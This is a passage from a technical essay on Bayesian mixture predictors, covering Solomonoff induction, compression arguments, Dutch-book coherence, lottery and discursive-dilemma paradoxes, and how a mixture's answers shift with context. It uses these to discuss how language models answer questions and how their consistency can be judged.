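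wᵢ(x)/wⱼ(x) = (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (νᵢ(x)/νⱼ(x)).

If two programs give the same probability to everything the predictor ever observes, the last factor is always 1 and their odds never change. For example, if one program is 10 bits longer than the other, its odds against the shorter one are 1 to 1,024 at the start and remain so after a trillion observations. One program for the fever might place the virus in the throat and the other in the lungs, yet both predict the same temperatures. An X-ray could distinguish them, but only if the predictor gets to see it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the general point that fitting the observations need not identify the mechanism behind them, which may take interventions or further assumptions.

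One can legitimately count the two programs as one hypothesis, since they compute the same probability rule. This doesn't change the forecasts, but it means the mixture could put all its weight on one hypothesis and still leave open where the virus is.

Leike also shows that posterior weights converge with probability 1 under the mixture's own probabilities. Under those probabilities, the expected value of a hypothesis's weight after the next observation equals its current weight, and any nonnegative quantity with this property converges. The limit need not be 0 or 1. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* says that the total weight of all the hypotheses consistent with the truth should approach 1, but doesn't specify how that weight is divided among them.

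The predictions of the best single hypothesis, as chosen by minimum description length (MDL), also merge with the truth, but Leike notes that the choice of hypothesis can keep changing forever. In that case, the predictor never settles on a particular model.

### Programs that diverge late

Some hypotheses agree with the truth for a long time and then depart from it. For example, if a record consists only of 1s, the program "ones until step T, then zeros" needs about K(T) more bits than "all ones" because it has to specify T. Its weight is therefore roughly 2^−K(T) times that of "all ones". Both programs make the same predictions until step T, so the data cannot lower that ratio before then.

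How easy T is to describe matters, as well as how large it is. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones, the mixture's probability for a 0 is within a constant factor of 2^−K(n). A break after exactly 1,000,000 ones is therefore more likely than a break after 982,093, although both are very unlikely. They admit that this looks strange, but argue that simple numbers do matter more often in the world. They add that a person who had lost count would average over nearby values of n, which would smooth out the peaks.

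Each of these hypotheses fails at its own step T, but others with later steps remain. Levin's bound helps show their combined weight. In his version the record is all zeros, and the chance of a 1 after n zeros is more than 1/(C n log² n) for some constant C. Summing this bound over all later steps gives a total proportional to 1/log n. Squaring the length of the record, say from a thousand observations to a million, only halves that figure. The total has to approach zero because of merging, but may do so extremely slowly.

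Levin cautioned that his estimate applies only to the universal prior. A 10,000-year record of daily sunrises doesn't imply that the chance of the Sun failing to rise tomorrow is about one in 3,650,000, because other evidence about the Sun matters too.

With enough data, the mixture predicts almost as a single hypothesis would, but its weight may still be spread over several accounts of the world.

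### The argument from compression

An argument about compression seems to lead to a different conclusion. It has four steps:

1. Good prediction is good compression.
2. The best compression of a body of data is its shortest description.
3. The shortest description of rich data is one unified account of what produced them.
4. So a strong enough predictor contains one coherent model of the world.

The first step is sound, because a predictor that assigns probability p to a symbol can be turned into a code that uses about −log₂ p bits for that symbol. A lower total log loss therefore means a shorter file. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon, to Ray Solomonoff and to Jorma Rissanen, who developed minimum description length (MDL). The idea also applies to language models, since they are usually trained to minimize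 log loss.

The problem with the second step is that a sum differs from its largest term. In the example with three hypotheses, a code that first names "all ones" and then uses it to describe 111 takes one bit. The mixture gave 111 a probability of 25/32, which corresponds to 0.36 bits. The mixture compresses better because it also includes the probability that the other hypotheses produced 111.

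The size of this gap depends on the kind of object. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the shortest program's contribution dominates the sum. This is true for finite objects produced by programs that halt, because Levin's coding theorem shows that counting all the programs for an object saves at most a constant number of bits over counting only the shortest. But sequence prediction relies on machines that keep producing output. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Levin conjectured that the same result holds for these machines, and Péter Gács proved him wrong.

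*Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* shows that for infinitely many sequences, the shortest program's share of the sum is at most one divided by the length of the sequence. For such a sequence a million bits long, the shortest program accounts for no more than a millionth of the mixture's probability. Measured as compression, this is a difference of only about 20 bits, which is negligible for file storage. So a predictor can compress a sequence almost as well as the shortest program does, even though that program contributes almost none of the predictor's probability.

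A predictor that relies only on the shortest program may not even define a single probability distribution because, as with dynamic MDL, the scores of the possible continuations can add up to more than the score of the sequence so far.

### Patchwork programs

Even if the shortest program did dominate, it might not be a unified account. A patchwork program, which follows different rules in different conditions, is still a single program and can be quite short.

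A program could predict how long dropped stones take to land using one strength of gravity everywhere. A patchwork version might use stronger gravity for laboratory B. Stating the condition and the extra number takes 60 bits. Before laboratory B reports anything, the patchwork has about a billion-billionth of the uniform program's weight, which is small enough to ignore safely.

Laboratory B's records then seem to show stones falling too fast. Suppose the uniform program gives each of ten records 1,024 times less probability than the patchwork does. It falls behind by 10 bits per record, or 100 bits in all. The patchwork started 60 bits behind, so it now leads by 40 bits, which is odds of 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. The mixture's forecasts now follow the patchwork, in which gravity is different inside laboratory B.

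A defender of the compression argument has a good reply. Suppose laboratory B's clock runs slow, and a program that models the slow clock needs 80 extra bits. On falling stones alone, it makes the same predictions as the patchwork, which needs only 60, so the patchwork is still favored by 2^20, or about a million, to 1. But laboratory B also times vibrating springs and radioactive decay, neither of which depends on gravity. If the patchwork needs another 60 bits for each of these, its total comes to 180. The slow-clock program accounts for all three sets of records with its original 80 bits, so it is favored by 2^100 to 1.

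With rich data, most patchworks thus need long programs, because one fact about the world can explain many kinds of observation, while each arbitrary exception has to be specified separately. Rathmanner and Hutter make a similar case. A hypothesis that hard-codes its evidence needs a program at least about as long as the shortest description of that evidence. Their example is the epicycles that ancient astronomers kept adding to keep the planets moving in perfect circles.

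This reply works best when the data come from one world that many instruments measure. It is weaker for conditions that the data haven't covered, because an exception for a laboratory that has yet to report is penalized only for its 60 bits of added length. It is also weaker when the data follow several rules. If people with incompatible beliefs wrote a collection of texts, the shortest description may well contain a separate rule for each group.

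Krestnikov's experiments come close to this last case. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

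When the errors were random, the largest model in the main series, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, it scored 48.8%, and the smaller models scored between 43.5% and 46.4%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The models showed no preference for the truth over a coherent alternative, which is what one should expect of a good compressor of the text, since half of the solutions followed the false rules.

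Krestnikov also tried to show that compression was the mechanism, and failed. The test used a false rule that added a number from a table to a product. If models penalize complicated rules, a longer table should have raised the correct solution's share. With tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. One possible reason, suggested by the arithmetic of patchworks, is that a model stores the table only once, and the compression it gains across more than a thousand problems can make up for the table's length. This doesn't explain why the model scored slightly higher with the simplest false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for that either.

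Another experiment, with models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how one of them was chosen for the training data. When the models could learn the rule for choosing it, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer chosen by the rule.

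## The kinds of coherence a mixture has and lacks

A mixture can combine several accounts of the world and still give answers that fit together. But a set of answers can be coherent in at least five different senses, and a mixture's answers are coherent in only some of them. In the table, a possible world is a way things could be that fixes the answer to every question under discussion.

| Kind of coherence | What it requires | Does a mixture have it? |
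|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic coherence | On fixed evidence, the probabilities obey the laws of probability | Yes |
| Coherence over time | New evidence changes the probabilities by conditioning | Yes |
| Order invariance | Rearranging the observations doesn't change their joint probability | Yes if every hypothesis has it, otherwise usually not |
| Deductive consistency | The yes-or-no answers don't contradict one another | Not always |
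| Truth in one world | All the yes-or-no answers are true together in some world the predictor considers possible | Not always |

The table assumes that each hypothesis in the mixture is probabilistically coherent. The next section covers a sixth kind of coherence, context invariance, which means giving the same answer to the same question whatever irrelevant text comes before it.

Most of these results follow from a property of averages. If every hypothesis satisfies an equation that only adds probabilities or sets them equal, the weighted average satisfies it too. But an equation that multiplies probabilities can hold for every hypothesis and fail for the average. The same is true of the requirement that every probability be 0 or 1, which a distribution must meet to describe a single world.

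### Probabilities on fixed evidence

Probabilistic coherence comes down to three laws. No probability is negative. A logical truth has probability 1. And if two statements A and B can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Write P for the mixture's probability, and wᵢ and νᵢ for the weights and hypotheses as before. For such a pair,

P(A or B) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(A or B) = Σᵢ wᵢ [νᵢ(A) + νᵢ(B)] = P(A) + P(B).

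The other two laws are even easier to check, as long as the weights sum to 1.

The best-known argument for obeying these laws is about betting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the system that gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening treats those probabilities as fair prices. It will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has then spent $1.30 on two tickets that will pay $1 between them. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is vulnerable to one.

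The argument also needs the converse, that obeying the laws of probability protects a bettor from a guaranteed loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this for finite sets of bets. If every price equals the bet's expected payoff, the expected net gain on any package of bets is zero, and a quantity that averages zero can't be negative in every case. A mixture prices bets this way, so no finite package of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss.

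Critics have pointed out that an incoherent bettor can refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that a bookie could reverse the bets and give the bettor a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the sure loss as a symptom of the bettor regarding each bet as fair even though the bets together can only lose. This seems right, and it makes the argument relevant to a system that never bets. The laws of probability also require certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out, which an ideal predictor may manage but a person or an actual machine can't.

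A technical exception is the mixture over Levin's wider class, whose programs may stop producing output partway through. Its probabilities for a 0 and a 1 might add up to only 0.98. If another symbol is certain to come, someone could buy a ticket paying $1 on each symbol from the predictor, spend $0.98 in total, and collect $1. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 removes the problem, as does counting "the sequence stops" as a third outcome.

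Coherence does very little to ensure that the probabilities are good. As Sterkenburg describes the established Bayesian view, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and a particular way of updating them, but leaves the prior weights open, so a mixture that starts with nearly all its weight on an absurd hypothesis is still coherent.

### Updating on new evidence

A predictor's probabilities could be coherent on each day yet change overnight for no reason. Coherence over time rules this out by requiring the predictor to update by conditioning. After it learns E and nothing more, its new probability of A must equal its old probability of A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E). A mixture meets this requirement by construction, since its forecast for a after x is the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x).

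There is a Dutch book argument for conditioning too, which the philosopher David Lewis devised. Suppose a doctor thinks a test has a 1/2 chance of coming back positive, and that a patient who tests positive has an 80% chance of being infected. But the doctor plans to raise the probability of infection only to 60% after a positive result. A bookie who knows the plan sells the doctor three bets at prices the doctor considers fair:

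- $0.40 for a bet that pays $1 if the test is positive and the patient is infected;
- $0.40 for a bet that pays $0.80 if the test is negative;
- $0.10 for a bet that pays $0.20 if the test is positive.

The doctor has paid $0.90. If the test is negative, the doctor collects $0.80 and loses $0.10. If it is positive, the doctor collects $0.20, and the first bet is now a bet on infection. The bookie buys it back at the doctor's new price of $0.60, so the doctor has again received $0.80 in total and lost $0.10.

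The bookie's strategy works only against someone with a fixed plan. Bas van Fraassen noted that a person who just reacts to evidence as it comes gives the bookie nothing to exploit in advance. Dmitri Gallow found that the possible pieces of evidence also mustn't overlap, because if they do, even a person who conditions can face a sure loss. Sequence prediction satisfies both conditions, since the mixture's rule for updating is fixed from the start and exactly one symbol comes next. The ratio also requires P(E) to be above zero. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the argument to evidence with probability zero, but the Solomonoff predictor never meets such evidence because it gives every finite sequence positive probability.

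Conditioning implies the martingale property, which is that the expected value of tomorrow's belief, judged today, equals today's belief. For any event A and data x, and with b standing for the next symbol,

Σ_b P(b | x) P(A | xb) = Σ_b P(A and b | x) = P(A | x).

In the earlier example with three hypotheses, "all ones" had a weight of 0.64 after 111. The mixture assigns probability 0.66 to another 1, which would raise this weight to 0.97, and 0.34 to a 0, which would lower it to zero. The expected weight after the next observation is 0.66 × 0.97 + 0.34 × 0 = 0.64, the same as the current weight. The weight will change, but its expected change is zero. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident in a hypothesis tomorrow should be more confident in it now.

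The words "judged today" matter because someone who already knows that the sequence is all ones can predict that the weight will rise to 0.97. That person's expectation differs from the mixture's, so the rise does not mean the mixture is incoherent.

Van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, the principle of reflection. Your probability for A now, given that your future probability for A will be r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives back the martingale property. The principle is controversial as a rule for people, because someone who expects to be drunk tonight has good reason not to adopt tonight's opinions in advance. An ideal mixture never forgets its data or reasons with impaired judgment, so its probabilities change only because it has seen more data.

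### When the order of observations matters

A sequence of observations is exchangeable, or order-invariant, if rearranging it never changes its joint probability. Flips of a coin with known bias are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence of flips depends only on how many are heads. A mixture of such coins is exchangeable too, because order invariance only requires certain probabilities to be equal. If νᵢ(110) = νᵢ(011) for every i, the weighted sums of these probabilities are also equal.

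The hypothesis "three ones, then zeros" isn't order-invariant, and including it makes the mixture of three hypotheses depend on order too. The mixture gives 1110 a probability of about 0.27, since both this hypothesis and the fair coin allow it, but gives 0111 only about 0.016, since only the coin allows it. In principle, hypotheses that each depend on order can cancel out. For example, if one rule makes the first flip heads for certain, another makes it tails, and both make every later flip fair, mixing them equally gives exactly a fair coin. But this requires precisely balanced weights, and the Solomonoff predictor instead gives simple patterns more weight than their rearrangements.

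The Solomonoff predictor lacks order invariance, which means that swapping the values of two observations can change its forecast. If a patient's temperature was 38 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, the forecast for Wednesday may differ from what it would be had the readings been reversed. This is not a defect, because whether order matters depends on the world, and it does matter for daily temperatures. The order in which the predictor learns the facts makes no difference if they are properly labeled, so learning "Monday's reading was 38" and then "Tuesday's was 40" leads to the same probabilities as learning Tuesday's reading first.

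In other cases order clearly shouldn't matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagine a company that has results for the first 50 of 100 patients in a headache drug trial. The company uses a predictor to generate the missing 50 results many times, then decides whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information, so the predictor ought to give the same answers whichever patient it fills in first.

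For data like these, Falck and colleagues use a narrower version of the martingale property. The probability of a given result must be the same for the next patient as for any later one, given the same data. This follows from order invariance, since one can swap the two patients. It also means that inventing intermediate patients can't change a forecast on average. If it did, the predictor would be learning from data it had made up, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. A mixture that conditions perfectly can still fail this narrower test when order matters. At the start, the mixture of three hypotheses gives a 1 a probability of 0.875 at the first position but 0.625 at the fourth. (How language models do on the test is a matter for a later section.)

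The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a striking converse. Under mild conditions, any predictor whose probabilities for an endless sequence are order-invariant is equivalent to a mixture of hypotheses that treat each observation as an independent draw from the same distribution:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

For coin flips, θ is the coin's unknown bias and π is the prior over its possible values. So someone who assumes only that the order of the flips doesn't matter must predict as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, even if they don't believe it has one.

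The sequence must be one that could go on forever. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are order-invariant. No mixture of independent draws fits, because any mixture that can produce either color gives some probability to drawing the same color twice.

### Losing independence

De Finetti's mixture consists of hypotheses under which each flip is independent of the others, but the flips are usually not independent under the mixture itself. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely. The probability of heads on any one flip is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. If the flips were independent under the mixture, two heads would have a probability of 0.25. The actual figure is

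P(two heads) = (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

The extra probability comes from learning. The first head raises the weight of the 90% coin from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of a second head is 0.82. If the predictor treated the flips as independent, the first head would not change its prediction for the second, and the predictor could never learn which coin it had.

The difference grows quickly with the number of flips. The mixture gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 17%, but multiplying ten separate forecasts of one half gives about 0.1%. Multiplying a system's answers to ten separate questions can therefore give a badly wrong result, even if each answer is exactly right for a mixture. Asking about all ten flips together avoids this error, as does asking about each flip on the assumption that the earlier ones came up heads and multiplying those answers.

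The separate answers also don't show what kind of uncertainty the system has. A coin known to be fair gets the same 0.5 on every flip, but all of that uncertainty is about chance, and more flips won't reduce it. With the other coin, much of the uncertainty is about which coin is being flipped, and a few flips will nearly settle that. Falck and colleagues point out that you can't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty from a single forecast, but you can from forecasts for longer sequences.

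### Three worlds and a majority

Suppose a predictor is unsure who came to a meeting. It gives equal weight to three possible worlds: Ann and Bob both came, only Ann came, or only Bob came.

| World | Ann came | Bob came | Both came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Only Bob | No | Yes | No |
| Probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The probabilities in the last row are coherent. Suppose the predictor must output yes or no, and outputs yes whenever the probability is above one half. Its answers are then that Ann came, that Bob came, and that they didn't both come. Each answer is more likely to be true than false, but together they contradict each other, so no world in the table has the row yes, yes, no.

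Taking the majority answer means reporting the median of the worlds' values instead of the mean, and medians don't always obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ann alone came in one world, Bob alone in another, and both in a third. The majority answers are that Ann came, that Bob came, and that they didn't both come. If the predictor treated these answers as certainties, it would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if Ann came, pay $1 for a similar ticket on Bob, and give away a ticket worth $1 if both came. It would lose $1 in all three worlds.

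A predictor's answers can also be consistent with each other but describe no world that it considers possible. Suppose the predictor is sure that exactly two of Ann, Bob and Carol came to a meeting, and each pair is equally likely. Each person then has a 2/3 chance of having come, so the predictor says yes when asked about each one. All three could have come without contradiction, but the predictor gives that outcome a probability of zero. An overseer who compared only these three answers would find nothing wrong and could take them as a coherent account of the meeting. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) uses an example with this structure and also asks whether all three statements are true, which exposes the problem.

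### Lotteries and courts

A standard much higher than 2/3 has the same problem. In the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, which is surely high enough to say that it will lose. But saying so about every ticket implies that none will win, which contradicts the fact that one will. The same contradiction arises for a mixture of a million equally weighted hypotheses, each with a different winner.

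The Lockean thesis is the rule of believing whatever is probable enough. Douven explains in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* that it conflicts with two principles that seem just as hard to deny. One is that if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe both together. The other is that it isn't rational to believe a contradiction.

The same problem occurs when groups vote. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, one finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. Their votes form the same table as those in the meeting. A majority finds a valid contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority finds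 the defendant not liable. The court will therefore find the defendant not liable if it votes only on the verdict, but liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they prove that no voting procedure meeting a few plausible conditions can always avoid it.

Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, made the parallel exact by treating equally likely worlds as voters, so a statement's probability is the share of worlds that vote for it. They used this to show that more complicated rules for accepting statements don't help either. Their result assumes that the rule depends only on formal features, such as probability and logical structure, and that anyone who accepts two statements also accepts their conjunction.

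The meeting example shows why. Suppose a rule accepts "Ann came", which is true in two of the three worlds. The worlds are equally likely, so nothing formal distinguishes that pair from the other two pairs, and the rule must also accept "Bob came" and "exactly one of them came". The three statements can't all be true, so the rule has accepted a contradiction. To avoid this, it must accept none of them, which leaves only the certainty that someone came.

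Dietrich and List trace both paradoxes to a theorem closely related to Kenneth Arrow's famous result that no voting system satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They ask for a rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs with four properties:

1. It works for any coherent probabilities.
2. Its beliefs are consistent, and it takes a side on every question.
3. Its belief about a statement depends only on that statement's probability.
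4. If every probability is already 0 or 1, it leaves them as they are.

No such rule exists, except for very simple sets of questions. The proof turns the rule into a voting procedure by applying it to the share of voters who support each statement. The theorem about voting shows that a procedure with these properties must always follow one particular voter. But a rule that depends only on the shares gives the same result no matter which voters hold which views, so it can't always follow one of them.

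Dropping the requirement that the beliefs settle every question hardly helps. If they must still include everything that follows from them, the only rule left is to believe what has probability 1. The Solomonoff predictor's beliefs would then never include one about which symbol comes next, because it always gives both possibilities nonzero probability.

### Whether to answer yes or no at all

Many Bayesians would say that the mistake was to turn probabilities into flat answers. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) presents this view through a scholar who believes every claim in her new book but also believes, knowing the record of such books, that it contains at least one error. Her Bayesian colleagues think this is a puzzle only if one insists on talking about belief instead of probability. Suppose the book has 500 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all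 of them are true is about 0.7%, so she can be 99% sure of every claim and more than 99% sure that the book contains an error.

This defense of the mixture is correct, because the contradiction in "yes, yes, no" comes from rounding and the underlying probabilities are consistent. But people still need yes-or-no answers. A court has to find the defendant liable or not, and a promotions committee has to promote the candidate or not. People who use or oversee an AI system also often want a yes or no when they ask it whether a statement is true or a program is safe.

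Easwaran's own proposal is less strict about flat beliefs. He scores a set of beliefs by how many are true and how many are false, and calls a set strongly coherent if no other set would do at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. The contradictory answers about the meeting meet this standard if each correct answer earns a point. They get exactly two of the three questions right in every world. Answers that describe a single world get three right if that world is the actual one and only one right otherwise, for an average of 5/3. No set of answers averages more than two, so no set can match the contradictory one in every world and beat it in some. Training a predictor only to get as many separate answers right as possible would therefore give it an incentive to contradict itself.

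An overseer who sees only the flat answers can't tell whether the probabilities behind them are coherent. Another system might give a 90% chance that Ann came, a 90% chance that Bob came, and a 10% chance that both came. It would also answer yes, yes, no, but its probabilities are incoherent, unlike the mixture's. If Ann and Bob are each 90% likely to have come, the chance that at least one stayed away is at most 20%, so the chance that both came must be at least 80%.

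### Ways to keep flat answers consistent

A predictor that has to give flat answers can avoid contradictions by raising its standard and giving no answer when none meets it. Suppose it gives n answers, each with a chance of error below 1/n. The chances of error add up to less than 1, so every answer is true in at least one world it considers possible. For the three questions about the meeting, each answer would need a probability above 2/3. All three have exactly 2/3, so the predictor would not answer any of the questions.

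Dietrich and List show that if the aim is only to avoid contradictions, the standard depends on the size of the largest group of answers that can't all be true together but could be if any one were removed. The total number of questions doesn't matter. If that group has k members, it's enough to require each answer to have a probability above (k − 1)/k. In the lottery, the group consists of a million statements, one for each ticket, that the ticket will lose, plus the statement that some ticket will win. The standard is then very slightly higher than 0.999999, which is each ticket's probability of losing, so the predictor can't say of any ticket that it will lose.

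A weaker option is to avoid only the more obvious contradictions. If the probabilities are coherent and every answer has a probability above 0.99, no group of 100 or fewer answers can contradict itself. This guarantee is useful to someone who compares a handful of answers at a time.

The other main approach is to let the answer to one question depend on the answers to others, which Dietrich and List consider the most acceptable solution. A court does this when it votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them. But this approach can lead a predictor to accept something to which it assigns a low probability. If it accepts that Ann came and that Bob came, it must also accept that both came, which has a probability of only 1/3. In the example with Carol, it would have to accept that all three came, to which it assigns probability 0. Another method picks the consistent set of answers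 closest to the probabilities, but for Ann and Bob the three worlds are equally close, so something else has to break the tie.

A predictor can also answer the questions in order, using its original probabilities for each one unless its earlier answers already settle it. Its answers will then never contradict each other, but they may depend on the order of the questions. If the predictor is asked whether Ann came to the meeting, then whether Bob did, then whether both did, it says yes each time. If it is asked first whether both came, it says no. If the next question is about Ann, it says that she came, so it must then say that Bob stayed away. If the next question is about Bob instead, it says that he came and Ann stayed away.

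## How a mixture gives different answers in different contexts

A predictor that must keep each new answer consistent with its earlier ones can give different answers about Ann and Bob when the questions come in a different order. A mixture's answers can change even without such a rule, because the weights of its hypotheses depend on all of its input. Text that has no bearing on the facts may still favor some hypotheses over others. A mixture therefore often lacks context invariance, though some of the changes in its answers are sound inference rather than errors.

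### Guessing who is writing

Suppose a predictor has learned from a medical reference work and a folk-advice forum, and assigns them equal probability of being the source of the current text. The text contains the question "Does going out with wet hair cause colds?" The probability of a "yes" is 5% if the source is the reference work and 80% if it is the forum, so the mixture's probability of a "yes" is 42.5%.

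Suppose also that 90% of the questions in the reference work have clinical wording and 10% have chatty wording, while on the forum it's the other way around. The predictor can then use the wording to infer which source a question probably came from.

| Wording | Weight of the reference work | Weight of the forum | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 42.5% |
| Clinical | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
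| Chatty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 72.5% |

The question is the same in both cases, but the answers are 60 percentage points apart.

A general formula gives the size of this gap. Let aᵢ be the probability that hypothesis i gives to a yes, and assume it is the same in every context. Let wᵢ(c) be the hypothesis's weight after context c. The mixture's answer is the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢ(c) aᵢ, so the gap between two contexts c and d is

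P(yes | c) − P(yes | d) = Σᵢ [wᵢ(c) − wᵢ(d)] aᵢ.

Each hypothesis contributes its change in weight times its answer. For the two wordings, this is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.05 + (0.1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = −0.6. (A patchwork program breaks the assumption, since its own answer can change with the context, and that change adds to the gap.)

The gap is zero if the context carries no information about which hypothesis holds. If both sources used clinical wording equally often, Bayes' rule would multiply both weights by the same number, and rescaling would restore their original values. The gap is also zero if all the hypotheses give the same answer, because the changes in weight add up to zero. Wording therefore matters most for questions on which the sources disagree, and it wouldn't matter for a question about how many legs a dog has, since the reference work and the forum presumably agree on that.

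A longer context can make the answers more stable. If each sentence is independent evidence about the source, each clinical sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the reference work by nine. After three of them, the odds are 729 to 1 and the probability of a yes is 5.1%. A chatty sentence at that point raises that probability only to 5.9%, whereas the same sentence at the start would have raised it from 42.5% to 72.5%.

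### Uncertainty about the world and about the source

The wording changed the forecast of what the source would write. It need not change the probability that wet hair causes colds.

Suppose the predictor gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, whichever the source. In the reference work, the answer is yes half the time if the claim is true and never if it is false, which gives the 5% figure. In the forum, the answer is yes 80% of the time either way. Since the wording depends only on the source, the claim still has a 10% chance of being true after either clinical or chatty wording, so the whole 60-point gap comes from uncertainty about the source.

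How strongly a yes supports the claim depends on its source. After clinical wording, a yes raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 42%, because the reference work would not contain a yes if the claim were false. After chatty wording, a yes raises the probability only to 11%.

Both 12.5% and 72.5% are correct as forecasts of text, but the difference between them becomes a problem when someone takes them as answers about colds. A doctor who types casually should get the same medical information as one who writes formally, but a predictor of text may give them different information. An answer about the world should change only if the context is more probable in some possible worlds than in others. For example, the answer should change if a chatty message reports the results of a large trial.

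### One conversation, one world

The predictor's own answers also become part of the context. Suppose it samples each answer, so that it answers yes 70% of the time when its probability for yes is 0.7, and then conditions on that answer. The resulting conversations have exactly the same probability distribution as if it had drawn a single hypothesis at the start and sampled every answer from it.

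To prove this, call the answers y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Sampling them one at a time produces the whole list with probability

P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ).

The first step is the chain rule of probability, and the second is the definition of a mixture. Suppose the predictor instead draws hypothesis i with probability wᵢ and takes every answer from it. Given that draw, the list has probability νᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ), and averaging over the draws gives the same sum. Nobody who sees only the answers can tell which procedure produced them, even if the questioner chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

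In the meeting example, three worlds were equally likely: Ann and Bob both came, only Ann came, or only Bob came. When asked whether Ann came, the predictor answers yes with probability 2/3. A yes rules out the world where only Bob came, so the predictor then answers yes about Bob with probability 1/2. These two answers determine its answer on whether both came. The three answers always describe one of the three worlds, whereas giving the majority answer to each question produced a contradiction.

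A second conversation starts from the original weights and may describe a different world. With equal weights, the probability that both conversations describe the same world is (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3. If the predictor were nearly sure of one world, with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the conversations would match about 82% of the time. With equal weights, an overseer who asked the three questions in three separate conversations would do even worse, because the answers would be independent and would fit none of the three worlds in 15 cases out of 27.

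*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how a language model generates text in a similar way. It treats the training text as the work of writers with differing beliefs and desires, and points out that each sampled token (a word or part of a word) adds information about the speaker. As a conversation continues, the predictor can therefore come to favor one source as well as one world. If the wet-hair predictor happens to say yes, the weight of the forum rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and later answers on other subjects will sound more like the forum.

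Consistency within a conversation is weak evidence of accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who gives each party an even chance of winning the next American presidential election. An honest forecaster would answer questions about 2025 by averaging over both outcomes. One who assumed a winner would give more confident answers that fit together well, but they would be excellent only if that party won and would fail completely if it lost. Paleka and colleagues warn that this gamble has a better chance of topping a benchmark than honest forecasting does. A single conversation sampled from a mixture similarly gives confident, consistent answers that depend on one assumption. The predictor's uncertainty shows only in its stated probabilities or across many conversations.

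### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* to explain how a chatbot plays a role. A chatbot told to think of an object generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without picking one object and keeping it. A set of objects therefore remains possible, which Shanahan and colleagues call a superposition.

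The evidence comes from the end of the game, when the player gives up and asks for the object. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had really chosen an object could not do this honestly. In a mixture with four equally likely objects left, the second reply would match the first a quarter of the time.

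*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this with the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version". In that version, the players secretly agree not to choose an object, and each answer only has to fit the ones before it.

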